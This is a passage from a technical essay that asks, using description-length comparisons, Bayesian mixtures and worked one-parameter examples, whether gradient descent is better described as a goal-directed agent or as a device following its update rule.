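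Stating the limit on the step also makes the description longer. A straight line has no lowest point, so without a limit there would be no best step. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of limit. A hard cap on the step's length gives steps of a fixed size, while a quadratic penalty gives steps that scale with the gradient. In the example, a cap of 1 would produce 10, 9, 8, 7, but gradient descent produces 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29, so the description has to specify a penalty.

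The agent description also has to specify a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that ordinary Euclidean length gives plain gradient descent, and that other norms give other optimizers. Under the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by the most it can stretch a vector, the best step is a simplified form of an optimizer called Shampoo. An agent description might be relatively short in that case, because naming the norm may be shorter than spelling out the matrix routine it implies. Naming the norm doesn't shorten the description of plain gradient descent, because its routine is a single multiplication.

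There is also an algebraic reason to doubt that the exact objective tells us much about a goal. Completing the square gives

∇L(θ)·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/2η = ‖Δθ + η∇L(θ)‖²/2η − η‖∇L(θ)‖²/2

The last term doesn't depend on the step, so minimizing the objective is the same as minimizing the squared distance between the step and −η∇L(θ). This objective is very close to the contrived utility function that rewards a system for following its own rule, except that it gives partial credit for steps that nearly follow the rule.

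### Counting symbols

To make the remaining difference concrete, suppose a small invented language has 64 symbols, so each takes 6 bits. Operators come before the things they act on, so the language needs no brackets. The symbols include *grad* for the gradient, *sq* for squared length and *argmin* for "the value that minimizes". Both descriptions output the step, and both define L and the value of η elsewhere, using the same number of bits.

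- **Device:** neg × η grad L θ
- **Agent, as derived:** argmin Δ + · grad L θ Δ / sq Δ × 2 η
- **Agent, after completing the square:** argmin Δ sq + Δ × η grad L θ

The device description has 6 symbols, or 36 bits. Completing the square shortens the agent description from 14 symbols to 10, or 60 bits. The margin is −24 bits, which makes "device" about 17 million times as probable as "agent" if both start out equally probable. If the agent description's length doesn't include the optimizer, as in the comparison by Orseau and colleagues, *argmin Δ* is removed and the margin shrinks to −12 bits, or about 4,000 to 1 in favor of "device".

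Those odds depend on the vocabulary. If we add a symbol *pull* for "the straight-line loss plus the step penalty", the goal becomes *pull L θ η Δ*, which takes 30 bits. If we don't count the optimizer's bits, the margin is now +6 bits, which reverses the earlier result and makes "agent" 64 times as probable as "device".

Not all real languages have a symbol for the gradient, which might seem to weaken the device, but gradient descent can be written without one. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a language that deliberately omits derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, using only 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Programs in it that learn even a trivial task well can be as rare as one in 10¹², which corresponds to about 40 bits. An evolutionary search that started from empty programs still found two-layer neural networks trained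 by gradient descent.

A general differentiation routine is longer but still modest. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits a small language model into 200 lines of plain Python, including the differentiation engine, the network, the optimizer and the training loop. A programmer with a modern library can replace the engine with a single call. The length of the differentiation code doesn't change the margin much, because the straight-line loss in the agent description also contains the gradient, so that length cancels along with L.

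An agent description could avoid *grad* by using the true loss with a very strong penalty, which forces a tiny step, and then scaling up the result. For a smooth loss this gives the gradient step in the limit:

−∇L(θ) = lim (ε → 0) (1/ε) · argmin over Δθ of [L(θ + Δθ) + ‖Δθ‖²/2ε]

However, a device description in the same language could also use this formula as its differentiation routine, so a saving of this kind is available to both descriptions.

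This is an instance of a general result. As Orseau and colleagues point out, adding an interpreter (the planning routine) turns any agent description into a device description when computing time is free. In the other direction, adding the wrapper "and value doing this" turns any device description into an agent description. Hence

−(length of wrapper) ≤ margin ≤ length of interpreter

In the invented language with a free optimizer, the wrapper takes 18 bits and the interpreter 12, so the margins of −12 and +6 both fall inside the range. If the agent description has to include its own optimizer, it is already a complete program and the upper limit is zero. The agent description can then be shorter only if a rule bars device descriptions from using words such as *argmin*. That rule would be hard to apply to gradient descent, where *argmin* and *neg* lead to the same function.

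The inequality holds for every system, including AlphaGo's policy network, as long as computing time isn't counted. But a device description of a go player may need the interpreter, because planning may be the shortest way to specify good moves. A device description of gradient descent doesn't need it, because someone can solve the minimization once on paper and use the solution, which is shorter than the problem.

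### Where the loss belongs

Both descriptions have contained L so far, but whether they should depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Let B be the number of bits needed to state the loss, including the training data. The possibilities in the invented language, with the optimizer counted, are as follows.

| Arrangement | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) | Margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both descriptions contain the loss | B + 36 | B + 60 | −24 |
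| The loss belongs to the environment and both can call it | 36 | 60 | −24 |
| The gradient arrives as an input, and the goal refers to the loss | 24 | B + 60 | −(B + 36) |
| The gradient arrives as an input, and the goal refers only to that input | 24 | 48 | −24 |
| The agent plans with a loss it already knows, while the device must contain it | B + 36 | 60 | B − 24 |

Moving the loss out of both descriptions leaves the 24-bit gap between them unchanged. The gap looks larger next to a total of 36 bits than next to 8 billion, but the Bayes factor depends only on the gap, so the smaller total shouldn't make anyone more confident in the conclusion.

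Treating the gradient as an input fits the boundary chosen at the outset and makes the device description even shorter. That description becomes "multiply the input by −η" and needs neither the loss nor the data. An agent description with the goal "lower L" must now specify L, which makes it billions of bits longer than the device description.

A goal that refers to a loss reading, such as the number a training program prints, doesn't need to define L, but it still has to predict steps. To work out which step lowers the reading most, the description needs a model of how the reading responds to a step, and the gradient is that model for small steps. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) sets up the one-step problem with the gradient g as a given quantity: minimize g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖², where λ corresponds to 1/η. The goal then takes 48 bits and the margin returns to −24. The agent description is shorter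 but has less content, because a goal of moving against an incoming list of numbers would be the same if those numbers had nothing to do with a loss.

The last arrangement in the table reverses the result, and it is easy to adopt by mistake. On Orseau and colleagues' grid, the agent descriptions use a complete map to plan, while the device descriptions use only the cell ahead. This difference is harmless on a small grid. The equivalent in a training run would be to treat the loss as part of a known environment that the agent can plan with, while showing the device only the current parameters. The device description would then have to contain all the training data to compute a gradient, so the agent description would be shorter by nearly B bits. That margin would come entirely from counting 8 billion bits of information in the length of the device description but not in that of the agent description.

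A fair comparison therefore gives both descriptions the same access to the loss. Their lengths then differ by only a small constant, and the device description is shorter in the vocabulary used here.

### Planning more than one step ahead

The one-step objective describes an unusually short-sighted agent, and adding up the objective over several steps isn't enough to make it far-sighted. In the example, starting at 10 with η = 0.1, the best single step has length 1. The best first step is 0.91 when planning two steps and 0.83 when planning three, and it shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. This happens because the term −η‖∇L(θ)‖²/2 lets the objective reach lower values where the slope is steep, so a planner does better by staying on the slope than by reaching the bottom.

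Vastola and colleagues avoid this problem in their multi-step version, which counts the loss itself at every moment instead of its approximate fall. Time is continuous, and the quantity to minimize is a property of the whole path:

J = ∫₀^∞ ( ‖θ̇‖²/2η + k·L(θ) ) e^(−γt) dt

Here θ̇ is the speed at which the parameters change, k sets how much the loss matters compared with fast movement, and γ is the discount rate. A large γ gives little weight to anything but the near future. The best path satisfies

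θ̈ − γθ̇ = ηk∇L(θ)

where θ̈ is the acceleration. When γ is large, the acceleration term becomes negligible on the best path, leaving

θ̇ = −(ηk/γ)∇L(θ)

This is gradient descent in continuous time, with a learning rate of ηk/γ per unit of time.

For the quadratic loss L(θ) = hθ²/2, Vastola and colleagues solve the equation exactly. One solution grows without limit and the other decays, and only the decaying one can minimize J. Its distance to the minimum shrinks at the rate √(γ²/4 + ηkh) − γ/2. If η, k and h are all 1, the rate is 1 without discounting, 0.62 at γ = 1 and 0.099 at γ = 10. The gradient descent formula is accurate to within about 1% at γ = 10, where it gives 0.1, but is far too high at γ = 1, where it gives 1. With many parameters, the best path looks like gradient descent in every direction only if γ is large compared with √(ηkh) for every curvature h in the loss. Otherwise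 it looks like gradient descent in only some directions.

This description of gradient descent uses three constants where the update rule uses one, although any three with the right ratio work, so we can choose ones that are short to write. It also matches gradient descent only when the steps are small. On a quadratic loss, the best path always approaches the minimum, so no choice of constants reproduces the run from 10 to −15 to 22.5.

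With light discounting the planner behaves quite differently. Vastola and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has two valleys:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁² − 1)² + θ₂² − θ₁/2

The shallower valley lies near θ₁ = −0.93, with a loss of 0.48, and the deeper one lies near θ₁ = 1.06, with a loss of −0.51. Between them, the loss rises to 1.03 at the top of a ridge. Gradient descent settles in the shallower valley when it starts on that side, because every small move from the bottom leads uphill. With η = k = 1 and γ = 0.1, the multi-step path instead climbs over the ridge to the global minimum, so the loss rises for part of the way.

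Vastola and colleagues' numerical method fixes the endpoint of the path in advance, so the plotted path alone doesn't prove that crossing is worthwhile. A rough calculation confirms that it is. Staying in the shallower valley forever gives J ≈ 4.8. Crossing at a constant speed in 1.5 units of time and then staying in the deeper valley lowers J to about −2.5, and the best path must do at least as well. They also derive the planner's speed by hand for the case without discounting. If the loss is zero at the global minimum, that speed is √(2ηkL(θ)). The planner therefore moves fastest where the loss is highest, whereas gradient descent stands still at the bottom of any valley.

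"It seeks the lowest loss" is a short and natural description of a goal, but in the double well a capable planner with this goal would cross the ridge. To describe gradient descent, we have to add that the planner hardly looks ahead and, in the one-step version, that it also relies on a straight-line approximation. Each addition makes the agent description longer, using bits to remove foresight that the goal would otherwise lead us to expect.

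The same framework yields many other learning rules. Vastola and colleagues obtain natural gradient descent by changing how the objective measures distance between parameter settings. If they assume the learner must infer the loss from noisy gradients, they get a rule much like Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its step sizes. With no discounting, they get a "ballistic" rule that depends on the square root of the curvature. In tests on two small image classifiers, a version of this rule generally beat plain stochastic gradient descent and did about as well as Adam or worse.

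Vastola and colleagues can even derive rules that don't follow the gradient of any function, by adding a drift, f(θ), that moves the parameters by default. The objective then penalizes only departures from the drift. If the loss is constant, following the drift exactly incurs no penalty, so *any* rule θ̇ = f(θ) is optimal for the objective with that drift. This is the contrived utility function again, with the whole rule stored in f. Vastola and colleagues want to explain why certain learning rules are useful, and their results don't depend on which description is shortest. For a compression test, though, we learn little from the proof that gradient descent is optimal for some objective in this family until we add the length of everything that the objective has to specify.

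### A bound on g

Kosoy's measure g asks how much longer a policy must be than its goal in order to do as well as the system does. Take the obvious goal for gradient descent, U = −L. Gradient descent does at least as well as itself, so it is one of the policies in the comparison, and the shortest such policy can't be longer than gradient descent. Its own description is L plus the differentiation routine, the subtraction and the learning rate. If c₁ is the length of those extra parts,

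min K(π′) ≤ K(π) ≤ K(L) + c₁

The description of the goal and the prior can't be much shorter than L either, because we can recover L from U by changing a sign:

K(U, M) ≥ K(L) − c₂

Subtracting gives

g for U = −L ≤ c₁ + c₂

The bound doesn't grow with the size of the network or the training data. It may also overestimate g. In the one-parameter example, the policy "go to zero" is shorter than gradient descent and reaches a lower loss in one step, so the true value of g for this goal is below the bound. Since g has a precise meaning only when it is large, a small constant doesn't support calling gradient descent an agent that pursues a low loss.

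But g is the maximum over *all* goals and priors, and the argument relied on −L being about as long as the policy. Suppose a short program draws pictures of digits and adds random noise, and someone trains a network on a million of them. The loss contains all million noisy pictures, so it is very long. The goal "recognize fresh digits from this program" is short, and gradient descent may serve it well. For this goal, comparing the policy with itself gives a bound of billions of bits, which is useless.

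This candidate probably fails for another reason. A rival policy could contain the short drawing program, generate its own pictures and train on those. It would be only slightly longer than the goal and should do about as well, which makes g small again. But this argument depends on the details of the example. To dismiss a different goal, or a prior that no program can compute, we would first have to find a short rival for it.

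Drawing the system's boundary so that the gradient is an input removes this difficulty. The whole policy is then "multiply the input by −η", which takes a few dozen bits plus the digits of η to describe. Since g can exceed the length of the policy by at most a constant, it is small for every goal and every prior, and there is no need to check them one by one.

### A bound on the telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* has a stricter condition on the goal, requiring the behaviour to be optimal for it. Gradient descent isn't optimal for −L, because it doesn't jump straight to the minimum. So telos doesn't allow "it minimizes the loss" as an agent description, nor does it allow recognizing digits as the goal in the previous example.

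A goal that does qualify is the squared distance between the step and −η∇L(θ). Gradient descent achieves the best possible score on it at every step, over any horizon, and no other behaviour does, so we need no extra bits to single out the actual behaviour. (The version before completing the square fails over longer horizons, because it rewards staying on steep slopes.) In the invented language, the behaviour takes B + 36 bits, this utility function takes B + 48, and the constant C, the cost of wrapping a behaviour in a utility function, is 18. Therefore

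telos from this goal = (B + 36 + 18) − (B + 48) = 6 bits

The 6 bits come from a single symbol, the minus sign that disappears when we complete the square. Any goal whose description must include both L and the step limit gives a telos of at most C plus a small constant.

If the behaviour includes the training data, goals that don't contain L again need a separate check. They have less room to succeed than under g, because a short goal that merely permits the gradient step also permits many others, and the bits needed to single out the actual steps count against it. With the gradient as an input, the behaviour takes only 24 bits plus the digits of η, so telos can't exceed that length plus C for any goal.

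## Which description better predicts a training run?

The lengths compared so far leave out the bits each description needs to encode the data, and the number of those bits depends on what the record of a run contains. The one-parameter example, L(θ) = θ²/2 with a start at 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, is small enough that we can count all the bits. After 25 steps the parameter has fallen to 0.718 and the loss to 0.26.

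The formulas come from Orseau and colleagues, who, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out, tested them only in small gridworlds. Applying them to a numerical procedure requires some new choices, so all the scores below are original calculations. For a record with a single context, the device mixture gives a probability of

M_d = (A − 1)! · T₁! · T₂! · … · T_A! / (T + A − 1)!

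where A is the number of possible actions, T the number of steps and T₁ to T_A the number of times each action occurred. The natural context for gradient descent is the sign of the slope. In this run the slope is always positive, so only one context ever occurs. The agent mixture uses the formula with an unknown error rate, averaged over equally weighted goals.

### Recording only the direction

If the record shows only whether the parameter went down or up, it reads "down" 25 times. The device mixture gives this a probability of 25!/26! = 1/26. For an agent that wants to reach the minimum, "down" is the best action every time, so the agent mixture also gives 1/26. Both mixtures need 4.7 bits, and the posterior is exactly one half.

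Adding goals doesn't break this tie. The run moves away from a target at 20 at every step, but with only two actions that target also scores 1/26, because error rates of 0% and 100% are equally likely under the formula.

Now allow a third action, "stay", which never occurs. The device mixture's probability falls to 2/(26 × 27) = 1/351. Let the agent mixture contain four targets, at 0, 20, 30 and 40. Only the first lies in the direction of travel, and it contributes a quarter of 1/26, or 1/104. The other three add less than a millionth of that. The posterior for "agent" is then

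(1/104) / (1/104 + 1/351) ≈ 0.77

The run is the same in every row of this table. With sixteen targets, again with only one below 10, the agent mixture gives the run a probability of 1/416, and the posterior drops to 0.46.

| Possible actions | Targets | Targets in the direction of travel | Agent | Device | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/26 | 1/26 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/104 | 1/351 | 0.77 |
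| 3 | 16 | 1 | 1/416 | 1/351 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1/26 | 1/351 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1/104 | 1/3276 | 0.97 |

The agent mixture needs bits to specify the target, and it needs more of them when the list of irrelevant targets is longer. A longer list of unused actions puts the device mixture at a disadvantage, because it has to learn a separate frequency for each action, while the agent mixture has only one error rate to learn however many actions there are.

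This difference also makes the result depend on the length of the run. With three actions and N targets, one of them in the direction of travel, the odds in favor of "agent" after T steps are (T + 2)/2N. With sixteen targets, 25 steps slightly favor "device", 30 steps give an exact tie, and 1,000 steps put the posterior for "agent" at 0.97, even though the parameter just keeps decreasing during the extra steps.

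The advantage disappears if the devices have the same kind of error rate, so that each has one favorite reaction out of three and departs from it at an unknown rate. The device mixture then gives a probability of 1/78, and against four targets the posterior for "agent" is 0.43 for a run of any length. The remaining difference of 0.4 bits comes from picking one target out of four rather than one reaction out of three.

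The result also depends on the choice of context. If the device reads the previous move instead of the slope, the first step forms its own context because it has no previous move. With two actions, the device mixture then gives a probability of 1/50 instead of 1/26, and the posterior for "agent" rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. The direction record is an extreme case because the result depends entirely on the frame. No margin in the table exceeds 5 bits, and every margin comes from the lists of actions and targets.

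Changing the rival description has a much larger effect. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses two ways of generating policies at random, one more goal-directed than the other, and divides a policy's probability under the more goal-directed method by its probability under the other. A policy drawn uniformly at random goes down at all 25 positions with probability 2⁻²⁵. If we instead place a reward beyond one end of the path or the other, with equal chances, and take the best policy for it, the probability is 1/2. The ratio is 2²⁴, or about 17 million to 1 in favor of a goal, for the same record that gave a tie. But any consistent reaction would score as high, including that of a ball rolling downhill, so the ratio only confirms that the steps aren't random.

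The direction record also doesn't show whether training succeeds. Cohen (2026) explains in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that gradient descent on a quadratic loss oscillates if the curvature is too high. In the example the curvature is 1, so oscillation begins when the learning rate exceeds 1. At 1.5, the parameter goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5 and the loss falls. At 2.5, the rate in the earlier example, the swings and the loss grow without limit. Both runs produce the same record, "down, up, down, up", because every step moves toward the minimum and overshoots it.

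With two actions, the goal "move toward the minimum" therefore scores 1/26 on the exploding run as well. The device mixture has to learn one reaction for each sign of the slope, from 13 downs and 12 ups, so it scores (1/14) × (1/13) = 1/182. The posterior for "agent" is 0.88, higher than for the run that works.

### Recording the size of each step

A more detailed record distinguishes these runs. Suppose it gives the size of each downward step as one of 256 values, from 0 to 10.2 in increments of 0.04. A code that treats all 256 values as equally likely then uses 8 bits per step, or 200 bits for the run.

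The agents on Orseau and colleagues' grid discount later rewards, so they do best by arriving as soon as possible. The equivalent here is an agent that wants to be at the minimum as soon as possible. Lecture notes from Princeton University derive the step that exactly minimizes a quadratic, known as the Newton step, which in one dimension is minus the slope divided by the curvature. From 10 it leads straight to zero. Gradient descent takes a tenth of that step, then a tenth of what remains, and so on, so the agent description is wrong all 25 times. Its cost is

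log₂ 26 + 25 × log₂ 255 ≈ 205 bits

which is slightly worse than guessing. The update rule predicts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and every later step correctly, so once someone has written it down it needs no further bits. If we allow it an unknown error rate, as we did the agent, it needs 4.7 bits for the whole run. The gap grows by about 8 bits with each step until around step 59, when the parameter is so close to zero that even the full jump rounds to nothing.

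The device mixture from the direction record doesn't contain this rule. It learns how often each step size occurs but doesn't relate size to slope, and it needs 193 bits. We can instead describe gradient descent as an agent that gets a reward for any step that lowers the loss and gives later steps no weight. All of gradient descent's steps qualify, but so do many others, from 255 of the possible values early in the run to 39 at the end. Specifying which one occurred each time brings the total to 179 bits. Comparing only these two descriptions would favor the agent by 14 bits, or about 16,000 to 1, although both do far worse than a rule that fits on one line.

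| Description | Steps predicted exactly | Bits for the 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | – | 200 |
| Goal: reach the minimum as soon as possible | 0 | 205 |
| Device mixture with one context | – | 193 |
| Goal: any step that lowers the loss | – | 179 |
| Goal: low true loss plus a step cost | 8 | 161 |
| Goal: low straight-line loss plus a step cost | 25 | 4.7 |
| Update rule with an unknown error rate | 25 | 4.7 |
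| Update rule with no errors allowed | 25 | 0 |

These figures leave out the length of each description, which doesn't grow with the run.

The step cost in the table is the earlier penalty on squared step length, with η = 0.1. Combined with the straight-line loss, it gives exactly the gradient descent step, so the agent description always predicts correctly and the two descriptions tie again at 4.7 bits each.

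With the true loss, the formula that Vastola and colleagues give for a quadratic makes the best step θ/11 instead of θ/10. That matches the record in only 8 of 25 cases, all in the second half of the run, where the steps are so small that the two predictions often round to the same value. The resulting 161 bits overstate the failure, because the scoring formula adds the same 8 bits whether the prediction is 0.92 or 10 when the answer is 1.00. A formula that accounted for the size of the error might add only two or three bits for a near miss. The earlier repair, a constant of 1/9 in the step penalty, would make all 25 predictions correct, so a run with a single parameter can't show whether the true loss or its approximation belongs in the goal.

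MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may change when a fine-grained variable replaces a binary one. They also prove that the highest possible score is the sum of log |D| over the decisions, where |D| is the number of options. For 25 steps, the maximum is 25 bits if each step is recorded as one of two directions, and 200 bits if each is recorded as one of 256 sizes. A coarse record therefore can't provide very strong evidence for or against a goal.

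### Is the step cost a goal or the rule again?

*Low straight-line loss plus a step cost* predicts the run perfectly, but it may do so only because it contains the update rule. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a general form of this problem, which it calls granularity. It is hard to tell a system directed toward a goal from one directed toward the same goal with an added condition. The paper's examples include winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. For gradient descent, the goal is to lower the loss, and the added condition is to do so in steps of one tenth of the slope.

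The table shows that the plain goal saves about 20 of the record's 200 bits, less than 1 bit a step. The step cost and the straight-line approximation save almost all the rest. So nearly all the predictive success comes from the part of the goal that we chose in order to reproduce the update rule.

A result by Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, shows how flexible step costs are. Natural gradient descent follows the steepest slope under a metric, a measure of step length that can vary from place to place. Shoji and colleagues take any update g that lowers the loss and look for a metric M under which g is the steepest descent. Writing y for the negative gradient, they need a symmetric, positive definite matrix with

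Mg = y

and they can construct one whenever y·g > 0, which means that the update points at least partly downhill. For rules that take discrete steps, the result in this form requires the steps to be small enough. In one dimension M is just a positive number, equal to the slope divided by the size of the step. From 10, a step of 1 is the best possible if M is 10, a step of 4 if M is 2.5, and the jump to zero if M is 1.

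A metric M that can change freely therefore fits any downhill behaviour, and only uphill moves could refute it. Shoji and colleagues present this as a unifying result about effective learning rules, and their proof constructs M from the update itself. This creates the same problem for a compression test as the drift term, because the metric stores the behaviour that the goal was supposed to explain.

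Plain gradient descent is a better case than most, since the same M of 10 works at all 25 steps. Someone who had seen only the first step could have used that value to predict the other 24. A goal with a constant step penalty captures this regularity, but so does the update rule, where the same constant appears as η = 0.1.

Attributing a goal to a system is usually useful because it predicts something further, such as what the system will do when its first choice isn't available. A traveller who wants to reach the airport will take a bus if the train is cancelled. If a step of 1 from 10 were impossible, the step-cost goal would predict the available step closest to 1, because the objective is equivalent to minimizing the distance from the gradient step. But an ordinary training program attempts the step of 1 and either succeeds or stops with an error. The one prediction that the goal adds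 to the rule is therefore false unless a programmer writes extra code to choose the closest available step.

### Recording only where runs end

The agent description seems to work best when the record of a run is very coarse. Suppose we run the example for 100 steps from each of 100 starting points between −10 and 10, and record only the final parameter to two decimal places. Every recorded value is 0.00. "It ends at the minimum of L" predicts this without the learning rate, the number of steps or any earlier parameter values.

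In the invented language with 6-bit symbols, *argmin L* takes 12 bits. Repeating the update rule takes 60, if the language has a symbol for repetition and defines the number of steps elsewhere. The agent description is 48 bits shorter, its clearest advantage so far, but a device description doesn't have to repeat the rule. With a symbol for "the place where a function is zero", the same endpoint can be described as the zero of *grad L*, in 18 bits. If the record contains only this one loss, the device description can be "0", in 6 bits.

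*The ground of optimization* uses endpoints of this kind to define an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target configurations from a much broader range of starting points, and continues to do so after disturbances. One of its examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the final answer stays the same.

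That robustness is unusual in a computer program, but it doesn't favor either description. Both predict the recovery, because the goal and the update rule both work from the current value. The essay's definition of an optimizing system also covers things that aren't agents. It includes a ball in a valley, and the essay classes a tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

The update rule also predicts when the program will miss its target, which the description "it seeks the square root of two" does not. With the essay's step size of 0.001, a start at −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a start at 30 makes the estimate grow without bound (both calculated here).

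Exceptions of the first kind become common when a loss has several valleys. Take the two-valley loss from the discussion of planning, with 100 evenly spaced starting values of θ₁ between −2 and 2, θ₂ starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.01. The top of the ridge is at θ₁ = −0.127, so 47 of the runs end in the shallower valley, and "it finds the lowest loss" is wrong about them. Correcting the description for these runs takes 103 bits, while guessing each run's valley by tossing a coin would take 100.

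The description "It finds the nearest minimum" does better. It is wrong for only 5 starting points, which lie between the ridge and the halfway point between the two minima, and it needs 33 bits. The update rule is right every time but still needs 6.7 bits, because the code isn't given the error rate in advance.

We could also say that each run ends at the bottom of the valley it starts in, which is correct for all 100 runs. With one important parameter, the boundary between the valleys is a single number. With many parameters, the boundary separates points whose downhill paths lead to different minima. Finding out which side a point is on generally requires following its downhill path, which again means applying the update rule.

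### Changing the loss during the run

So far every record has come from a fixed loss. Kenton and colleagues object that a compression test uses only what a system does, so it might mistake an accidental fit for agency. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. MacDermott and colleagues make a related point about their own measure, which describes behaviour only in observed situations. They suggest that interventions may help separate real goals from goals that merely fit. A compression test can take account of this by including the interventions in the record.

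After ten steps of the example, the parameter is at 3.49. Suppose someone now replaces the loss with (θ − 20)²/2, which has its minimum at 20. The slope becomes negative, so the parameter starts to rise, reaching 5.14 at the next step and 16.6 at step 25. The direction record shows 10 downs followed by 15 ups.

| What the descriptions can use | Agent (bits) | Device (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the new loss: a fixed target at 0 against one fixed reaction | 26.3 | 26.3 |
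| Both use the current loss: "toward its minimum" against "against its slope" | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| The agent knows its goal, but the device must learn a reaction to each sign of the slope | 4.7 | 7.5 |

The agent and device descriptions still tie in both fair comparisons. "Minimize the current loss" and "step against the current slope" each take the loss as an argument, so both predict the turn as soon as the loss changes. The step-cost goal and the update rule also tie on step sizes, for the same reason. In the last row, the agent description gains 2.8 bits because the goal already contains information that the device mixture has to learn from the record.

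A lookup table predicts the run much worse. Suppose it lists the step gradient descent took at each position before the loss changed. When the parameter passes back through those positions, it moves up, but the table still lists a step down. With 256 possible values, correcting the table takes about 8 bits a step, or roughly 120 bits for the last 15 steps. Changing the loss is therefore a good way to distinguish a procedure that responds to its loss from a fixed list of movements. It doesn't help decide whether the procedure has a goal or follows a rule, because the rule responds to the loss too.

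*The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a tiny change would send it to a different target. Changing a few memory registers can redirect a robot, but there is generally no such change for a ball in a valley. Gradient descent resembles the robot in this respect, provided that replacing L also replaces its gradient. In the essay's program, one line computes the objective and another computes the gradient from a formula that a programmer worked out by hand. The program uses only the gradient to update the estimate, so if someone changes the 2 to a 3 in the objective line alone, the estimate still goes to the square root of two, and the objective settles at 1 instead of 0.

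"It steps against the computed gradient" is still true of that run, but "it minimizes its objective" is not. Modern training software usually derives the gradient from the loss automatically, so changing the loss also changes the gradient. The two descriptions predict equally well under a changed loss because of that link.

Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests a harder test, in which the loss stays the same but the system's actions have a different effect. They point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room. Gradient descent would face the same kind of change if, after step 10, a fault reversed the sign of each step it computed. Because the slope is positive, gradient descent computes a step down, but the fault moves the parameter up, from 3.49 to 14.6 by step 25, and the loss rises from 6.1 to 106.

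An agent that wanted a low loss and knew about the fault would start to output "up". Gradient descent outputs "down" all 25 times. The agent description is therefore wrong 15 times and needs 26.3 bits, while the update rule needs 4.7. The odds are about 3.3 million to 1 in favor of "device", even though the record contains only directions.

The result would be different if the software calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the procedure's *output*, after the fault, instead of the parameter. The fault would then reverse the gradient's sign too, and the steps would lower the loss again. Gradient descent adapts to a change if and only if the change is reflected in the derivative it receives. The update rule lets us predict this, but "it wants a low loss" leads us to expect adaptation whether or not the derivative reflects the change.

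## Does neural-network training follow the loss it is said to minimize?

In a real network, unlike the one-parameter example, the curvature of the loss changes along the path, the steps are often too large to approximate smooth descent, and each step usually uses only a small part of the data. Optimization researchers have therefore looked for other functions that describe the path better than the loss does. Their papers make no claim about agency, but each function they propose could serve as the goal in an agent description, so we can ask how well it compresses the path. The bit counts and the worked examples with one or two parameters below are original calculations.

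### Small steps and the modified loss

If a parameter slid down the loss continuously, always in the steepest direction, it would follow the gradient flow:

θ̇ = −∇L(θ)

Gradient descent replaces this curve with straight jumps. Each jump uses the slope at its starting point, so it lands slightly off the curve. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, the first step goes from 10 to 9, while the flow reaches 9.048 at time 0.1.

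Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a different loss whose gradient flow passes closer to the actual steps. To first order in the learning rate, it is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term penalizes steep places. For a quadratic loss hθ²/2, where h is the curvature, we can derive it by hand. One step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. A flow θ̇ = −cθ multiplies it by e^(−cη) in a time η. The two agree if

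c = −ln(1 − ηh)/η = h + ηh²/2 + η²h³/3 + …

If we keep only the first two terms of c, the flow descends the loss cθ²/2 = hθ²/2 + ηh²θ²/4. The slope of the original loss is hθ, so the second term is η/4 times the slope squared, as in the general formula.

In the example, the flow on the modified loss goes from 10 to 9.003 in the first step. After 25 steps, gradient descent is at 0.718, the modified flow at 0.724 and the plain flow at 0.821.

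We can measure this improvement in bits using the earlier record of 25 step sizes, each of which takes one of 256 possible values. If we predict each step from the position where it starts, continuous descent on L predicts 13 of the 25 sizes correctly and needs 123 bits. Continuous descent on the modified loss predicts at least 24 correctly and needs at most 17 bits. The modified loss therefore saves at least 106 bits, which is more than the 54 bits (nine symbols in the invented language) needed to write its extra term.

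The update rule describes the same record in only 4.7 bits without the correction, because the extra term corrects gradient flow, not gradient descent. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which recovers the term from observed steps, notes that comparing a step with −η∇L would leave nothing to explain, so its experiment compares the step with the flow instead. This holds for full-batch training, in which every step uses all the training data.

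With one parameter and a quadratic loss, the modified loss is a multiple of the original (1.05 times, in the example), so it changes the speed of training but not the path. With more parameters, it can also affect which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin study a model that predicts y as a·b·x from a single data point. Every pair of parameters with ab = y/x fits perfectly, so the minima form a curve. At a small learning rate, gradient descent follows the flow on the original loss to one point on the curve. At a larger one, it takes a longer path and ends at a point where the parameters are smaller overall. Both runs minimize L, so describing them that way doesn't distinguish the minima they reach. The flow on the modified loss matches the actual path more closely than the flow on L does.

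The correction works only for moderate learning rates. In the derivation above, the logarithm is undefined once ηh reaches 1. At a learning rate of 1.5, the parameter in the example jumps back and forth across the minimum. No flow on a fixed one-parameter loss can do this, because it would have to move left and then right through the same points. Changing the loss therefore can't make smooth descent an accurate description of the run.

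### Large steps and the edge of stability

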